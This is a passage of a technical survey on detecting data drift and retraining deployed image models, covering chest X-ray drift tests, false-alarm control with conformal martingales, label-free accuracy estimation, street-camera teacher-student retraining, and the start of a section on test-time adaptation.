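Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 frontal chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. That is about 131 usable images a day. The researchers kept only images from the ten most-used machines, so the data contain little of the drift that a newly bought machine would cause.

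Kore and colleagues took a classifier that others had trained on X-rays from elsewhere, fine-tuned it on 10,000 Trillium images from the first half of 2016, then froze it. It gives a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The labels came from a program that searches radiologists' written reports for these findings.

Each drift detector turned every image into a short list of numbers and compared the lists from two periods. One used the classifier's 14 probabilities. Another used 512 numbers from an autoencoder's compressed code, rather than the reconstruction error that the Aalborg study used. A third combined the two lists.

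### Three tests for a difference between old and new images

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one number at a time, such as the probability of pneumonia. Let F_old(z) be the share of old images with a probability of at most z, and F_new(z) the same share for new images. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 30% of the old images but only 18% of the new ones have a pneumonia probability below 0.1, Z is at least 0.12. With 500 images from each period, Z exceeds 0.086 by chance in 5% of comparisons. Testing all 14 probabilities makes a false alarm more likely, so the Bonferroni correction tests each at 0.05 / 14, or 0.36%. Z then has to exceed about 0.11.

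Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists at once. It needs a measure of similarity between two images a and b, usually

κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

This equals 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets the scale, and researchers often use the median distance between the images in the two samples. Then

MMD² = average κ(old, old) + average κ(new, new) − 2 · average κ(old, new)

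where the averages leave out the similarity of an image to itself. If two images from the same period have an average similarity of 0.6, and an old and a new image have 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0, or 0.2. If nothing has changed, it is close to 0. To find out whether 0.2 could be chance, the program mixes all the images, deals them at random into two groups and recomputes MMD², perhaps 999 times. The p-value is the share of these results, counting the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

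Another test trains a classifier to tell old images from new, using half of the images for training and the rest for testing. If the two periods do not differ, its accuracy should be close to chance. With 500 test images, an accuracy above about 54% is significant at the 5% level. Operators can also look at the images that the classifier most confidently classifies as new, which may reveal what has changed.

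In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. They applied ten kinds of change to the data, including noise, rotation and the removal of one class. The table shows how often each method detected a change.

| Test | 100 new images | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the model's probabilities | 47% | 65% | 70% | 79% |
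| MMD on the model's probabilities | 35% | 47% | 50% | not run |
| MMD on the code of an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 53% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier for old and new | 21% | 42% | 51% | 67% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on raw pixels | 36% | 47% | 54% | 72% |

The simplest combination did best, despite the strict correction for multiple tests. MMD compares every image with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the sample size, and Rabanser and colleagues used it on at most 1,000 images. Kore and colleagues used MMD throughout, including on the classifier's probabilities, where it did clearly worse than Kolmogorov–Smirnov in this table. Kore and colleagues' detectors may therefore have been less sensitive than they could have been, though X-rays may behave differently from small pictures.

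### What happened in March 2020

For the pandemic test, Kore and colleagues drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with 30 days between them, and moved both periods forward through the record. The detector that combined the probabilities with the autoencoder's code detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. The design causes some delay because a 30-day period fills only gradually with pandemic images. Fewer people came to hospital for other reasons that spring, and the researchers lengthened the period when 30 days yielded fewer than 500 images.

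Because both periods move, this detector measures recent change rather than distance from the training data. If a pandemic changed the images for a year, both periods would soon contain pandemic images and the detector would stop signalling drift, even though the classifier would still be receiving images unlike those of 2016. Keeping a fixed reference set from the training period avoids this, though every winter may then look like drift.

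The classifier's accuracy hardly changed. Kore and colleagues measured it by the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random image with a finding above a random image without it, averaged over the findings. The stable AUROC should not reassure a hospital much, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the result shows only that the model still recognised the old ones. The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If pneumonia becomes rarer but looks the same, the AUROC stays the same while a larger share of the alarms is false, as in the first section's example of the quiet season.

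The researchers also changed the mix of patients artificially, comparing 4,000 reference images with 4,000 new ones. They replaced between 5% and 50% of the new images with images from a single group. The combined detector noticed the change when 5% of the images were replaced with those of patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for patients over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference. Extra men became detectable at 40% with samples of 4,000, but with samples of 500 the p-value never fell below 0.1. The pandemic was evidently a much larger change than any of these, since 500 images were enough to detect it. Trillium takes a month to collect 4,000 images, and a small clinic could take a year.

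The averaged accuracy scores changed little in most of these tests too. Scores for individual findings changed more, but with 14 findings and several measures, an operator would have to watch many noisy curves.

### Eighteen false alarms a year

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. A hospital that tests every day therefore gets an average of 365 · 0.05 ≈ 18 false alarms in a year without drift. If the daily tests are independent, the chance of having no false alarms that year is 0.95³⁶⁵, which is less than one in a hundred million. If each test uses the last 30 days of images, the average is still 18, but the alarms come in runs of several days because neighbouring tests share most of their data. These runs make the false alarms look more convincing.

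Testing each day at a significance level of 0.05 / 365, or about 0.014%, limits the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, but makes the detector less sensitive. With 500 images from each period, the gap that a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires rises from 0.086 to about 0.14. A shuffling test with 999 repetitions cannot produce a p-value below 0.1%, so it would need at least 7,299 repetitions to raise an alarm. The 5% limit covers only one year of testing.

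Factories have a long tradition of control charts for this problem, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applies them to radiology. One chart raises an alarm when the day's average score lies more than three standard deviations from its usual value. For a bell curve this happens by chance on 0.27% of days, or about once a year. Another chart, CUSUM, adds up small deviations:

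S ← max(0, S + z − k)

Here z is the day's deviation, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. If the average shifts permanently by one standard deviation and k is 0.5, S grows by about 0.5 a day and passes an alarm threshold of 5 after about ten days. The three-standard-deviation rule would miss most days of such a drift. The paper's examples are growing shares of CT slices in the wrong orientation and of pictures that are not chest X-rays. Both are easier to detect than a change in patients.

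### A bound on false alarms for the whole deployment

Conformal test martingales bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the camera or scanner runs. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain them as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A version for unlabelled X-rays works as follows:

1. Give each image a strangeness score, such as its distance from the most similar earlier image in some list of features.
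2. Rank the newest image among all images so far. If 29 of 1,000 are stranger, its conformal p-value is (29 + u) / 1,000, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. Start with a capital of 1. For each image, multiply the capital by 1 + ε · (p − 0.5), where ε is chosen before p is known. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.
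4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold c.

If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. A threshold of 100 therefore means at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole stream, according to the documentation of a software package, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026).

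Suppose that new images become stranger, so that p-values now spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. With ε = −1, the capital grows by about 19% per image and reaches 100 after about 27 images, a few hours at Trillium. But while nothing changes, the capital typically shrinks by about 4.4% per image. If the change comes after a year of 48,000 images, the capital will have fallen to a number with more than 900 zeros after the decimal point, and recovering would take about 12,600 images, or three months. Strategies that can stop betting, such as the one in *WATCH*, lose less.

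Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that with the standard method the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their remedy starts a new bet at every image. If M(k, t) is the capital at image t of a bet that began at image k, the alarm depends on

S(t) = Σ_k w_k · M(k, t)

The weights w_k add up to at most 1, which keeps the bound on false alarms. A bet that began near the change has lost nothing, so its only disadvantage is its small weight. In the example above, with weights proportional to 1 / k^1.1 as in one of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's simulations, the alarm would come after about 110 images instead of 12,600. The delay now grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that no method with the same guarantee can do better in the long run. In the simulation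 with these weights, their version was up to about 350 times faster.

An operator may prefer faster detection, even with an occasional false alarm. With all weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 48,000, the first false alarm comes after at least 48,000 images on average, or one year at Trillium. The standard method with this kind of guarantee can also be slow, with a delay that grows with the square root of the threshold.

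These guarantees assume that the stream does not change before the drift, and that the order of the images carries no information. Trillium's record has three images per patient on average, and a patient in intensive care may have an X-ray every day. Monday's patients differ from Sunday's, and influenza returns each winter. The detector will eventually raise an alarm about these patterns, which is statistically correct but not useful to the operator.

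### Changes that do no harm

Rabanser and colleagues describe harmless drift, which operators would want to ignore. They trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and then gave it photographs taken from the other side. The tests correctly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also found a significant but harmless difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers had long treated as one random collection. The difference is partly in how the sixes lean.

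Foundation models make detectors more sensitive to this kind of change as well as to dangerous ones. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took features from four of them and measured how typical each new road picture was of the training pictures. Their simplest score is the cosine similarity between the new picture's features f and the average training features f̄:

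c = f · f̄ / (‖f‖ · ‖f̄‖)

More elaborate versions fit a mixture of Gaussians or a neural network to the training features. Keser and colleagues tested these scores on road pictures with fog, changed light or unfamiliar objects. They report that the scores identified unusual inputs better than existing methods, and that discarding the lowest-scoring pictures improved the accuracy of a separate network that labels every pixel. Unusual pictures were therefore also more likely to cause mistakes in this setting. Each score applies to a single picture, so an operator still needs a rule for when a growing number of unusual pictures counts as drift.

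Features from a general network can also respond to things that the deployed model ignores. In *Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models*, Piano, Garcea and colleagues (2024) studied a model that finds the parts of an invoice. They added invoices with a background picture, which barely affected the model. When these made up 10% of a batch, a separate pretrained network distinguished such batches from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.75, while the model's own features scored 0.50, no better than guessing. When the background colour changed instead, the model's own features did better, scoring 0.98 against 0.82 for the separate network. Most of the detectors became reliable once more than about 20% of the images were new.

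In chest X-rays, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, constructed a drift that is harmless by definition. The last layer of their classifiers computes 18 outputs z from 1,024 features h:

z = W · h + b

Because there are so many more features than outputs, there are directions v for which W · v = 0. Adding such a v to the features of every image leaves the outputs unchanged. In all six experiments that did this, an MMD test on the features raised an alarm, while the same test on the outputs never did. All six alarms would have wasted the operator's time, because the operator uses only the outputs.

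Badea and colleagues then altered real X-rays in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness, adding blur or noise, and rotating the image. The feature test detected 97% of these changes and the output test 52%, and each raised a false alarm on unaltered images only one or two times in 30. Typically, about 87% of the shift in the features, measured by its squared length, was in directions that don't affect the five outputs they studied. The output test can also miss a change that makes the model wrong without changing the spread of its answers.

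Operators also need to know what kind of drift has occurred, because the response depends on it. If a finding has become more common, adjusting the threshold may be enough, but a faulty machine needs a technician. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) examines feature tests and output tests for identifying the kind of drift, as neither requires training another model for each new batch. According to Badea and colleagues, using the two together can help to separate covariate shift from label shift.

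*WATCH* addresses the same problem by adjusting for mild covariate shift. When the images change, a small network estimates how much more common each kind of image has become, and the method uses these estimates to reweight the old examples before it computes p-values. In a test on small photographs, the standard martingale raised an alarm when less than half the pictures were slightly brightened, but the weighted one did not. The weighted one did raise an alarm when 70% of the pictures were severely brightened. If the weighted martingale raises an alarm but one that uses only the images does not, Prinster and colleagues attribute the alarm to concept shift.

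However, the weighted martingale needs the correct label of every new case, because its strangeness score is the model's error. Only the part that monitors the images works without labels. The researchers also corrected one of their theorems, which needs an extra assumption about how the data depend on the past. They say the correction does not affect the experiments.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

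A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, so its average confidence on new images estimates its accuracy on them. For example, if its confidence is 0.95 on 80 images and 0.60 on another 20, its estimated accuracy is 88%.

Neural networks are often too confident, so a common way to estimate their accuracy on unlabelled images uses a confidence threshold. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled old images. The operator sets the threshold so that the model's confidence exceeds it on exactly 900 of those 1,000 images, say at 0.62. If confidence exceeds 0.62 on only 820 of 1,000 new images, the estimated accuracy for the new period is 82%.

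Both methods assume that confidence and correctness remain related as they were before, but drift can change that relationship. A network may confidently mistake a new disease for a familiar one. Under pure concept shift, such as a new definition of a finding, both methods are certain to fail because the model's outputs do not change. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, conclude that confidence-based estimates may work in practice but cannot be guaranteed. Confidence also failed to predict useful updates at the wildlife cameras.

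On X-rays, how well a drift signal predicts the loss of accuracy depends on how accuracy is measured. Badea and colleagues used the shift in average probabilities after each alteration to predict the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the truth (0 or 1). Across classifiers and kinds of alteration that the prediction rule had not been fitted to, the prediction was off by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average rise. For the loss in AUROC, the same signal did 63% worse than guessing, and a feature test did 43% better. This can happen because a uniform rise in all probabilities worsens the Brier score but leaves the order of the images, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Their classifiers were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, and all the alterations were artificial.

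*CheXstray* (Soin, 2022) reports a more encouraging result, in which a drift signal that needed no labels correlated with measurements based on labels. The study ordered a collection of chest X-rays by date, using 2007 to 2013 for training and validation and 2014 to 2017 for testing. It simulated drift in various ways, and strong simulated drift may move every signal at once, making the signals agree more than they did at Trillium.

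Pure label shift is easier, as *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows with an example about pneumonia. Suppose a model flags 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If a share π of patients has pneumonia, the model flags a share of

0.8 · π + 0.1 · (1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7 · π

When the flagged share rises from 17% to 24%, π has doubled from 10% to 20%. The operator can then work out the new precision without labels, using the formula in the first section. This calculation is valid only if pneumonia still looks the same on X-rays. That was not true during the pandemic, which brought a pattern that had been uncommon.

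Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's errors. It need not be accurate, because the method uses it only to sort images into likely large and small errors:

1. On labelled data, choose a cut-off for the true error and another for the predicted error, so that at most 20%, for example, of the cases above the predicted cut-off have small errors in truth.
2. After deployment, count the share of new cases above the predicted cut-off.
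3. Compute a lower bound on this share that holds at all times at once, and raise an alarm when it exceeds the old rate of large errors by a tolerance.

On four tabular datasets, such as one of house prices, the error models explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet the selected cases remained mostly correct after drift. The bound on false alarms holds only if low-error cases with a high predicted error do not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in their data. On chest X-rays, Badea and colleagues could only build error models that explained 6% to 8% of the variation in errors. The method then predicted harm no better than guessing, though they do not consider this a fair test of it.

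### Labelling 139 random images

An operator who needs to know the accuracy can measure it on a random sample. If the accuracy is a and the acceptable margin is e, the required number of images is about

n = 1.96² · a · (1 − a) / e²

Estimating an accuracy near 90% to within 5 points requires 3.84 · 0.09 / 0.0025 = 138.3, so 139 images. The factor 3.84 is 1.96², which puts the estimate within that margin in about 95% of samples. The number of images needed does not depend on how many the hospital takes.

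| Margin at an accuracy of 90% | Images to label |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 |
| 5 points | 139 |
| 3 points | 385 |
| 2 points | 865 |
| 1 point | 3,458 |

A monthly audit of 139 images would cover about 3.5% of Trillium's stream. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the accuracy measured in the sample would be below 85% about nine times in ten. An unchanged model would also score below 85% about 3% of the time, so over 12 audits the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly a third. This is a milder form of the repeated-testing problem. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) solves it with bounds on the error rate that remain valid however often the operator checks, but this takes more labels. On three tabular datasets, the method needed 537 to 803 labelled cases to detect a harmful change, while *WATCH* needed 116 to 190 at the same 1%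 bound on false alarms.

The audited sample has to be random. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that always audits 90 men and 10 women because its patients once had that mix. In their example, the audit finds 7 false alarms among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% in total. If the population changes to 90% women, the audit still shows 9%, but the true rate is about 19% (the paper gives slightly different totals, which do not match its counts). A new random sample would reflect the change even if nobody had noticed it. Labels that a program extracts from radiologists' reports would be cheaper, but Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect that program too.

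Rabanser and colleagues labelled only the images that the classifier, which tells old images from new ones, was most confident were new. Very few labels were enough to show whether a change was harmful, but this method measures accuracy on the most unusual images, so it probably understates accuracy on the whole stream.

Rare findings are the main difficulty for random audits. Measuring a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 points takes 139 images with the finding, so if 5% of patients have it, the audit needs about 2,800 random images. Labelling more of the images with intermediate scores, and weighting those labels down to compensate, reduces this number, but finding the cases the model confidently missed still means looking through many normal X-rays.

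## Retraining street-camera models while they run

A street scene can change within minutes, too fast for people to label new training images. Developers of street-camera systems therefore let a large neural network label some of the frames. They then use these pseudo-labels, as if they were correct, to retrain the small network that analyses the live video.

### Why street cameras run small models

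Sending video to a distant data centre is expensive. *Ekya* (Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system that retrains models on site, puts the upload capacity of a mobile or satellite link at 3 to 10 megabits a second, enough for a couple of high-definition cameras. Links also fail, and many European cities require operators to process traffic video locally. Operators therefore install a computer, called an edge server, near the cameras. It typically handles tens of video streams.

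An edge server cannot run a large model on every stream. *RECL* (Khani, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2023) used a large and a small version of the same detector, YOLOX-X and YOLOX-Nano. YOLOX-X has 99 million parameters and needs 282 billion arithmetic operations per frame. YOLOX-Nano has 0.9 million parameters and needs 1.1 billion operations per frame, about 256 times fewer.

A small network can recover some of the lost accuracy by specialising in one scene. In *Towards Automatic Model Specialization for Edge Video Analytics*, Rivas, Guim and colleagues (2021) trained a small detector on images from a single fixed camera and compared it with the same detector trained on images from similar cameras. The specialised version had a higher mAP in nine of ten scenes, by 2% to 87%. The exception was a scene with only one car, which was too little to learn from.

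Small networks also lose more accuracy on unfamiliar scenes. Rivas and colleagues took five detectors trained on general photographs and tested them on footage from the fixed cameras. The three large detectors scored about as well as they had on the photographs, or better, while the two small ones lost 8% and 25% of their mAP.

Bhardwaj and colleagues showed why a small model needs frequent retraining. They divided dashboard video from one city into ten periods of 200 seconds and trained a small and a large classifier on the first five. On the last five, the large classifier, without further training, was nearly as accurate as a small one that they kept retraining on the latest video. The early images therefore contained most of the information needed for the later ones, but the small network could not retain it. The large network was 13 times slower. Continual retraining made the small model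 up to 22% more accurate than training it once or on other cities. The gain may be smaller for a fixed camera, because a dashboard camera keeps moving into new streets.

### One retraining cycle

The large network is called the teacher and the small one the student. A cycle works as follows:

1. The camera sends a sample of its recent frames to the retraining program. RECL samples more often when the teacher's labels are changing quickly.
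2. The teacher labels the sampled frames. Rivas and colleagues first find the moving part of each frame with a mixture of Gaussians, the method described in the section on surveillance cameras, and give the teacher only that part. Their teacher accepts 768 by 768 pixels, and a full high-definition frame has 3.5 times as many, so cropping keeps distant people larger.
3. The program trains a copy of the student on the pseudo-labels. Ekya uses a method that also preserves some of what the student learned earlier.
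4. The program compares the candidate models on labelled frames. RECL includes the model already in use, so a failed update need not replace it.
5. The best model goes to the camera, and the cycle starts again.

Ekya repeats the retraining cycle every 200 seconds in its experiments, and RECL every 30 seconds. Other systems try to skip unnecessary cycles. *EdgeMA* (Wang, 2023) describes a device that checks each batch of frames for a change in the images, then for a change in the mix of labels, before deciding whether to adapt.

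Frequent updates harmed many of the wildlife classifiers, which were trained on images from earlier months and had to classify the next month's. A street camera's next few minutes usually resemble the last few, so a model that fits recent footage has a much better chance of fitting the footage that follows.

### When a retraining pays for itself

Retraining and live analysis share the edge server's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run neural networks. While retraining takes up part of their capacity, the live program may have to skip frames, and its accuracy drops. Suppose accuracy falls by d points during a retraining that lasts R minutes, and is g points above its old level for the rest of a period of T minutes. Retraining raises the average accuracy if

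g · (T − R) > d · R, which means T > R · (1 + d / g)

If a camera's accuracy is 70%, and retraining lowers it to 58% for four minutes and then raises it to 78%, d is 12 and g is 8. The break-even period is 4 · (1 + 12/8), or ten minutes. Average accuracy is 70% over ten minutes and 76.7% over an hour. If the improvement faded steadily to nothing as the scene changed, it would have to last 12 minutes after the update to make up for the loss, compared with six minutes at full strength.

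Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which two cameras share three GPUs for 120 seconds. A simple rule gives each camera half the capacity and splits that half evenly between retraining and live analysis. The durations and averages below follow from their figures.

| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the old model | 65% | 50% |
| Accuracy during retraining | 49% | 37.5% |
| Thorough retraining: duration | 113 s | 107 s |
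| Thorough retraining: accuracy afterwards | 75% | 90% |
| Thorough retraining: average over 120 s | 50% | 43% |
| Cheaper retraining: duration | 87 s | 67 s |
| Cheaper retraining: accuracy afterwards | 70% | 85% |
| Cheaper retraining: average over 120 s | 55% | 59% |

Thorough retraining produces the best models, but both cameras would have done better without it, because it finishes just before the period ends. Retraining that uses less compute is worthwhile for camera B but not for camera A. The calculation leaves out any benefit from the new models after the 120 seconds.

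### How Ekya divides the computing time

In each period, Ekya chooses which models to retrain, with which settings, and how much GPU capacity each job receives. The settings include the number of passes through the data and the number of layers to train. The compute needed for retraining varied by a factor of up to 200 depending on the settings. Two combinations of settings gave the same accuracy, about 76%, but one used six times as much compute as the other.

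Ekya tests only promising settings, because trying every setting in full would use up the computing time it is meant to save. It runs each test with a few passes through a small part of the new data and extrapolates from the results. With five passes through a tenth of the data, the estimates were off by a median of 5.8%. A scheduler then moves small shares of a GPU, such as a tenth, from one job to another that should raise average accuracy more. The scheduler took 9.4 seconds of each 200-second period for ten cameras and eight GPUs.

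Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Ekya on dashboard video from two public collections and on 24-hour recordings from fixed cameras at a building and five road junctions. Ekya's accuracy was up to 29% higher than that of a baseline that always used the same retraining settings and the same split of GPU capacity. In simulations based on recorded runs, Ekya did better with four GPUs than the baseline did with 16. With a target accuracy of 75% on the dashboard video, a second GPU raised the number of cameras Ekya could handle from two to eight, while the baselines handled at most four.

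The 29% gain comes from good scheduling, because the baseline also retrains. Retraining itself gives a gain of up to 22%. Both figures come from recordings of a day or less, which include no change of season.

The short cycle is also why Bhardwaj and colleagues rejected retraining in a data centre. With eight cameras and a cycle of 400 seconds, sending the sampled frames over a mobile link and fetching the new models would take 432 seconds. A fixed camera may not need such a short cycle. Khani and colleagues expect that traffic-light cameras mostly need an update only every few hours, when the light or weather changes. Seven minutes of data transfer would then not matter much, unless the law forbids sending the video away. Any accuracy lost during retraining would also be spread over hours.

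Hardware is another obstacle to short retraining cycles on site. According to *DaCapo* (2024), which addresses retraining on small autonomous machines, Ekya and RECL need mid-size to cloud-scale servers with several powerful processors. A computer in a street cabinet may have much less computing power.

### Reusing models from earlier conditions

Street scenes recur with the time of day and the weather, so an operator can keep old models and switch back to them. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a simple version of this by storing a few dozen earlier models and choosing the one whose training data had the most similar mix of classes to the current video. Its average accuracy was 72%, against 78% for Ekya. The rule matched the label distribution but did not account for covariate shift, and two periods with the same share of cars and pedestrians can still look different, for example in the rain.

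RECL instead chooses a model by its expected accuracy. It stores models from all the cameras it serves and uses a small network to predict which ones suit a new frame. The network is trained on how well each stored model did on sampled frames. RECL then tests the ten most promising models, along with the camera's current model and its last retrained one, on frames that the teacher has just labelled. It sends the best model to the camera at once and starts retraining from it. To divide the GPU's time, RECL trains one camera's model for about a second at a time, then picks the camera whose accuracy improved most in its latest turn.

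In a preliminary test on 71 hours of driving video, Khani and colleagues trained a model on each 30-second segment of the first 30 hours, which would make 3,600 models, and tested them on the other 41 hours. With eight cameras sharing the computing power, choosing the best old model for each segment gave an mAP of about 0.35, compared with 0.24 for continual retraining. The difference was larger in the worst 1% of segments, at 0.24 compared with 0.07. When a car entered a tunnel, switching to an old model restored accuracy about a minute sooner than retraining.

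This test assumed that the best old model was always chosen, with no overhead, as the wildlife study did when it picked the best earlier model by its test score. The complete RECL system must select a model during operation, but it still improved mAP by up to 9.0% over three earlier systems, which needed at least 3.2 times as much computing power to match it.

RECL removes stored models that it has rarely chosen in the last 3,000 selections, which Khani and colleagues equate with about a day of video. That suits cameras on cars in one city, but at a fixed camera it could delete a model trained on snow long before the next winter. Archiving such models would let an operator reuse them when the season returns. Sharing one store between cameras also helps, since a nearby camera may already have recorded the same conditions. *ECCO* (2025) uses correlations between cameras to reduce the resources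 needed for continual retraining.

### Falling back on a larger model

Rivas and colleagues discuss an alternative to retraining, a cascade in which the most specialised model analyses every frame and a larger, more general one takes over when the small model's confidence is low. With Khani and colleagues' two detectors, the small model takes 1.1 billion operations per frame, and the large one adds 282 billion for each frame it receives. If 2% of frames go to the large model, the average is about 7 billion operations per frame. If the small model is unsure about 60% of frames after a change of season, the average is about 170 billion.

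A cascade can therefore handle a short disturbance, such as a passing fog bank, but it uses too much compute under lasting drift. Rivas and colleagues add that it would keep running a small model that is no longer reliable, though they infer this from the design and did not measure it. With these two detectors the waste would be slight, because the small one adds less than 1% to the compute the large one uses. A worse risk is that the small model stays confident while it makes new mistakes, so those frames never reach the large model.

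### Errors that the teacher passes on

Retraining on pseudo-labels relies on the teacher staying accurate in the new conditions. Suppose the teacher finds 95 of 100 pedestrians on a clear day but only 60 of 100 in fog at night, and the student finds 90% of those each time and no others. Measured against the teacher, the student scores 90% in both conditions, but the share of all pedestrians it finds falls from about 86% to 54%.

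Ekya and RECL measure accuracy against the teacher's labels, so their results would not reveal such a loss. Bhardwaj and colleagues did compare their teacher with human labels on part of their data and found the two very similar. Khani and colleagues' test of candidate models protects against a badly trained student, but it cannot detect the teacher's mistakes. If a stored model found pedestrians the teacher had missed, the test would count those detections as false alarms and might reject the better model. Training makes this worse because it treats unlabelled pedestrians as background, so a student that could still find some of them learns to ignore them.

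Rivas and colleagues measured the effect by training the same student on human labels and on the teacher's labels. The teacher's labels gave similar results in some scenes and clearly worse results in others, mostly those dominated by small objects, such as distant people, which the teacher had often missed. Raising the confidence threshold for labels from 0.3 to 0.5 made little difference, because the teacher produced few false detections to filter out.

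### Filtering the labels of roadside thermal cameras

With thermal images, false detections can be the larger problem. Pettirsch and Garcia-Hernandez (2025), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Roadside Thermal Imagery*, adapted a detector to new roadside cameras without human labels from those sites. Their cameras, like the Aalborg camera, use a relative scale. They trained a teacher (YOLOv7) and a student (YOLOv7-tiny) on human-labelled images from nine inner-city cameras. The teacher then labelled video from eight other sites in the city, on rural roads and on motorways.

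They filtered the teacher's detections before training the student, using the fact that the camera stands still while traffic moves:

1. Take the median value of each pixel over many frames, which gives a picture of the empty road.
2. Run the teacher on this picture. Anything that it detects there and also in the live frame is not moving, so delete it.
3. Track the remaining objects, and delete any that last for fewer than 30 frames, or one second.
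4. Give each object the class that the teacher assigned to it most often along its track.

On four further cameras with human labels, the two deletion filters raised the precision of the pseudo-labels from 65.7% to 89.0%, while recall fell from 63.9% to 59.1%. False detections dropped from 1,076 to 224. The vote on classes changed very little. The filters also delete labels for parked cars and vehicles in traffic jams. Pettirsch and Garcia-Hernandez limit the harm by also training the student on the teacher's original confidence scores, which are usually high for real vehicles.

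To stop the student from forgetting the earlier sites, they mix in some old images, for which a frozen copy of the previous student supplies the labels. The training loss is

L = α · L_new + (1 − α) · L_old

where L_new measures the student's errors on the pseudo-labels and L_old its departures from the frozen copy. In the better version, α is the number of new sites divided by the number of all sites. For one new site and eight old ones it is 1/9, so a single camera cannot pull the model far.

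The table shows mAP at an overlap of 0.5, measured against human labels.

| | Nine original sites | Eight new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, human labels only | 0.505 | 0.328 |
| Student, human labels only | 0.562 | 0.314 |
| Student, also pseudo-labels, no frozen copy | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Student, also pseudo-labels and frozen copy | 0.576 | 0.403 |

The frozen copy made little difference at the new sites, but without it the student lost almost a quarter of its score at the old ones. Adding the new sites one at a time gave a score of 0.376 instead of 0.403. Pettirsch and Garcia-Hernandez suspect that the student still forgot some of what it had learned, because pedestrians, for example, never appear at the motorway sites.

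At the new sites, the student ended up much more accurate than its teacher, so the teacher's accuracy is not a strict upper limit. The filters probably explain part of the difference, because they add information about movement that the teacher lacks. It is unclear how much they contribute, because the published results include no student trained on unfiltered labels and each figure comes from a single training run.

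Filters that delete or rename detections cannot restore an object the teacher missed. For example, the teacher scored 0.016 on e-scooters at the new sites, and the student's score on them fell from 0.024 to 0.017 after training on the pseudo-labels.

The experiment also tested new places, with training and test videos from the same eight cameras, but did not follow one camera through a year. Pettirsch and Garcia-Hernandez leave it to later work to recognise automatically when a deployed model needs retraining.

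An operator can check the teacher whenever conditions change noticeably, for instance after the first heavy fog. The random audit described for X-rays works here too, with a person marking the pedestrians in frames taken far apart in time. That person should mark the frames before seeing the teacher's boxes, because someone correcting existing boxes can easily overlook the people the teacher missed.

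## Models that adapt themselves to unlabelled images over long runs

Test-time adaptation does not need a second, larger network to label frames, as the street cameras in the previous section did. The deployed network changes some of its own parameters while it works, using only the incoming images and its own predictions, so the developer does not have to supply the original training data. But nothing outside the network corrects its mistakes. The Gaussian mixtures in surveillance cameras also update themselves, but they only have to describe a pixel's recent colours, whereas a network that adapts itself can lose the ability to recognise a pedestrian.

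### What Tent updates

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which put each feature on a standard scale before passing it on. For a feature with the value x, such a layer computes

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, and then x′ = γ · x̄ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and the scale γ and shift β are parameters that the network learned in training. A frozen network uses the μ and σ of its training images. Suppose these are 10 and 4, so that a value of 14 becomes +1. If a film of dust on the lens halves every value of the feature, the 14 turns into 7, and the layer outputs −0.75. With the mean and standard deviation of the dusty images, 5 and 2, the 7 becomes +1 again.

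Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, built a widely used method on these layers:

1. Take a batch of new images, for example 64, and compute μ and σ from the batch itself.
2. Classify the images.
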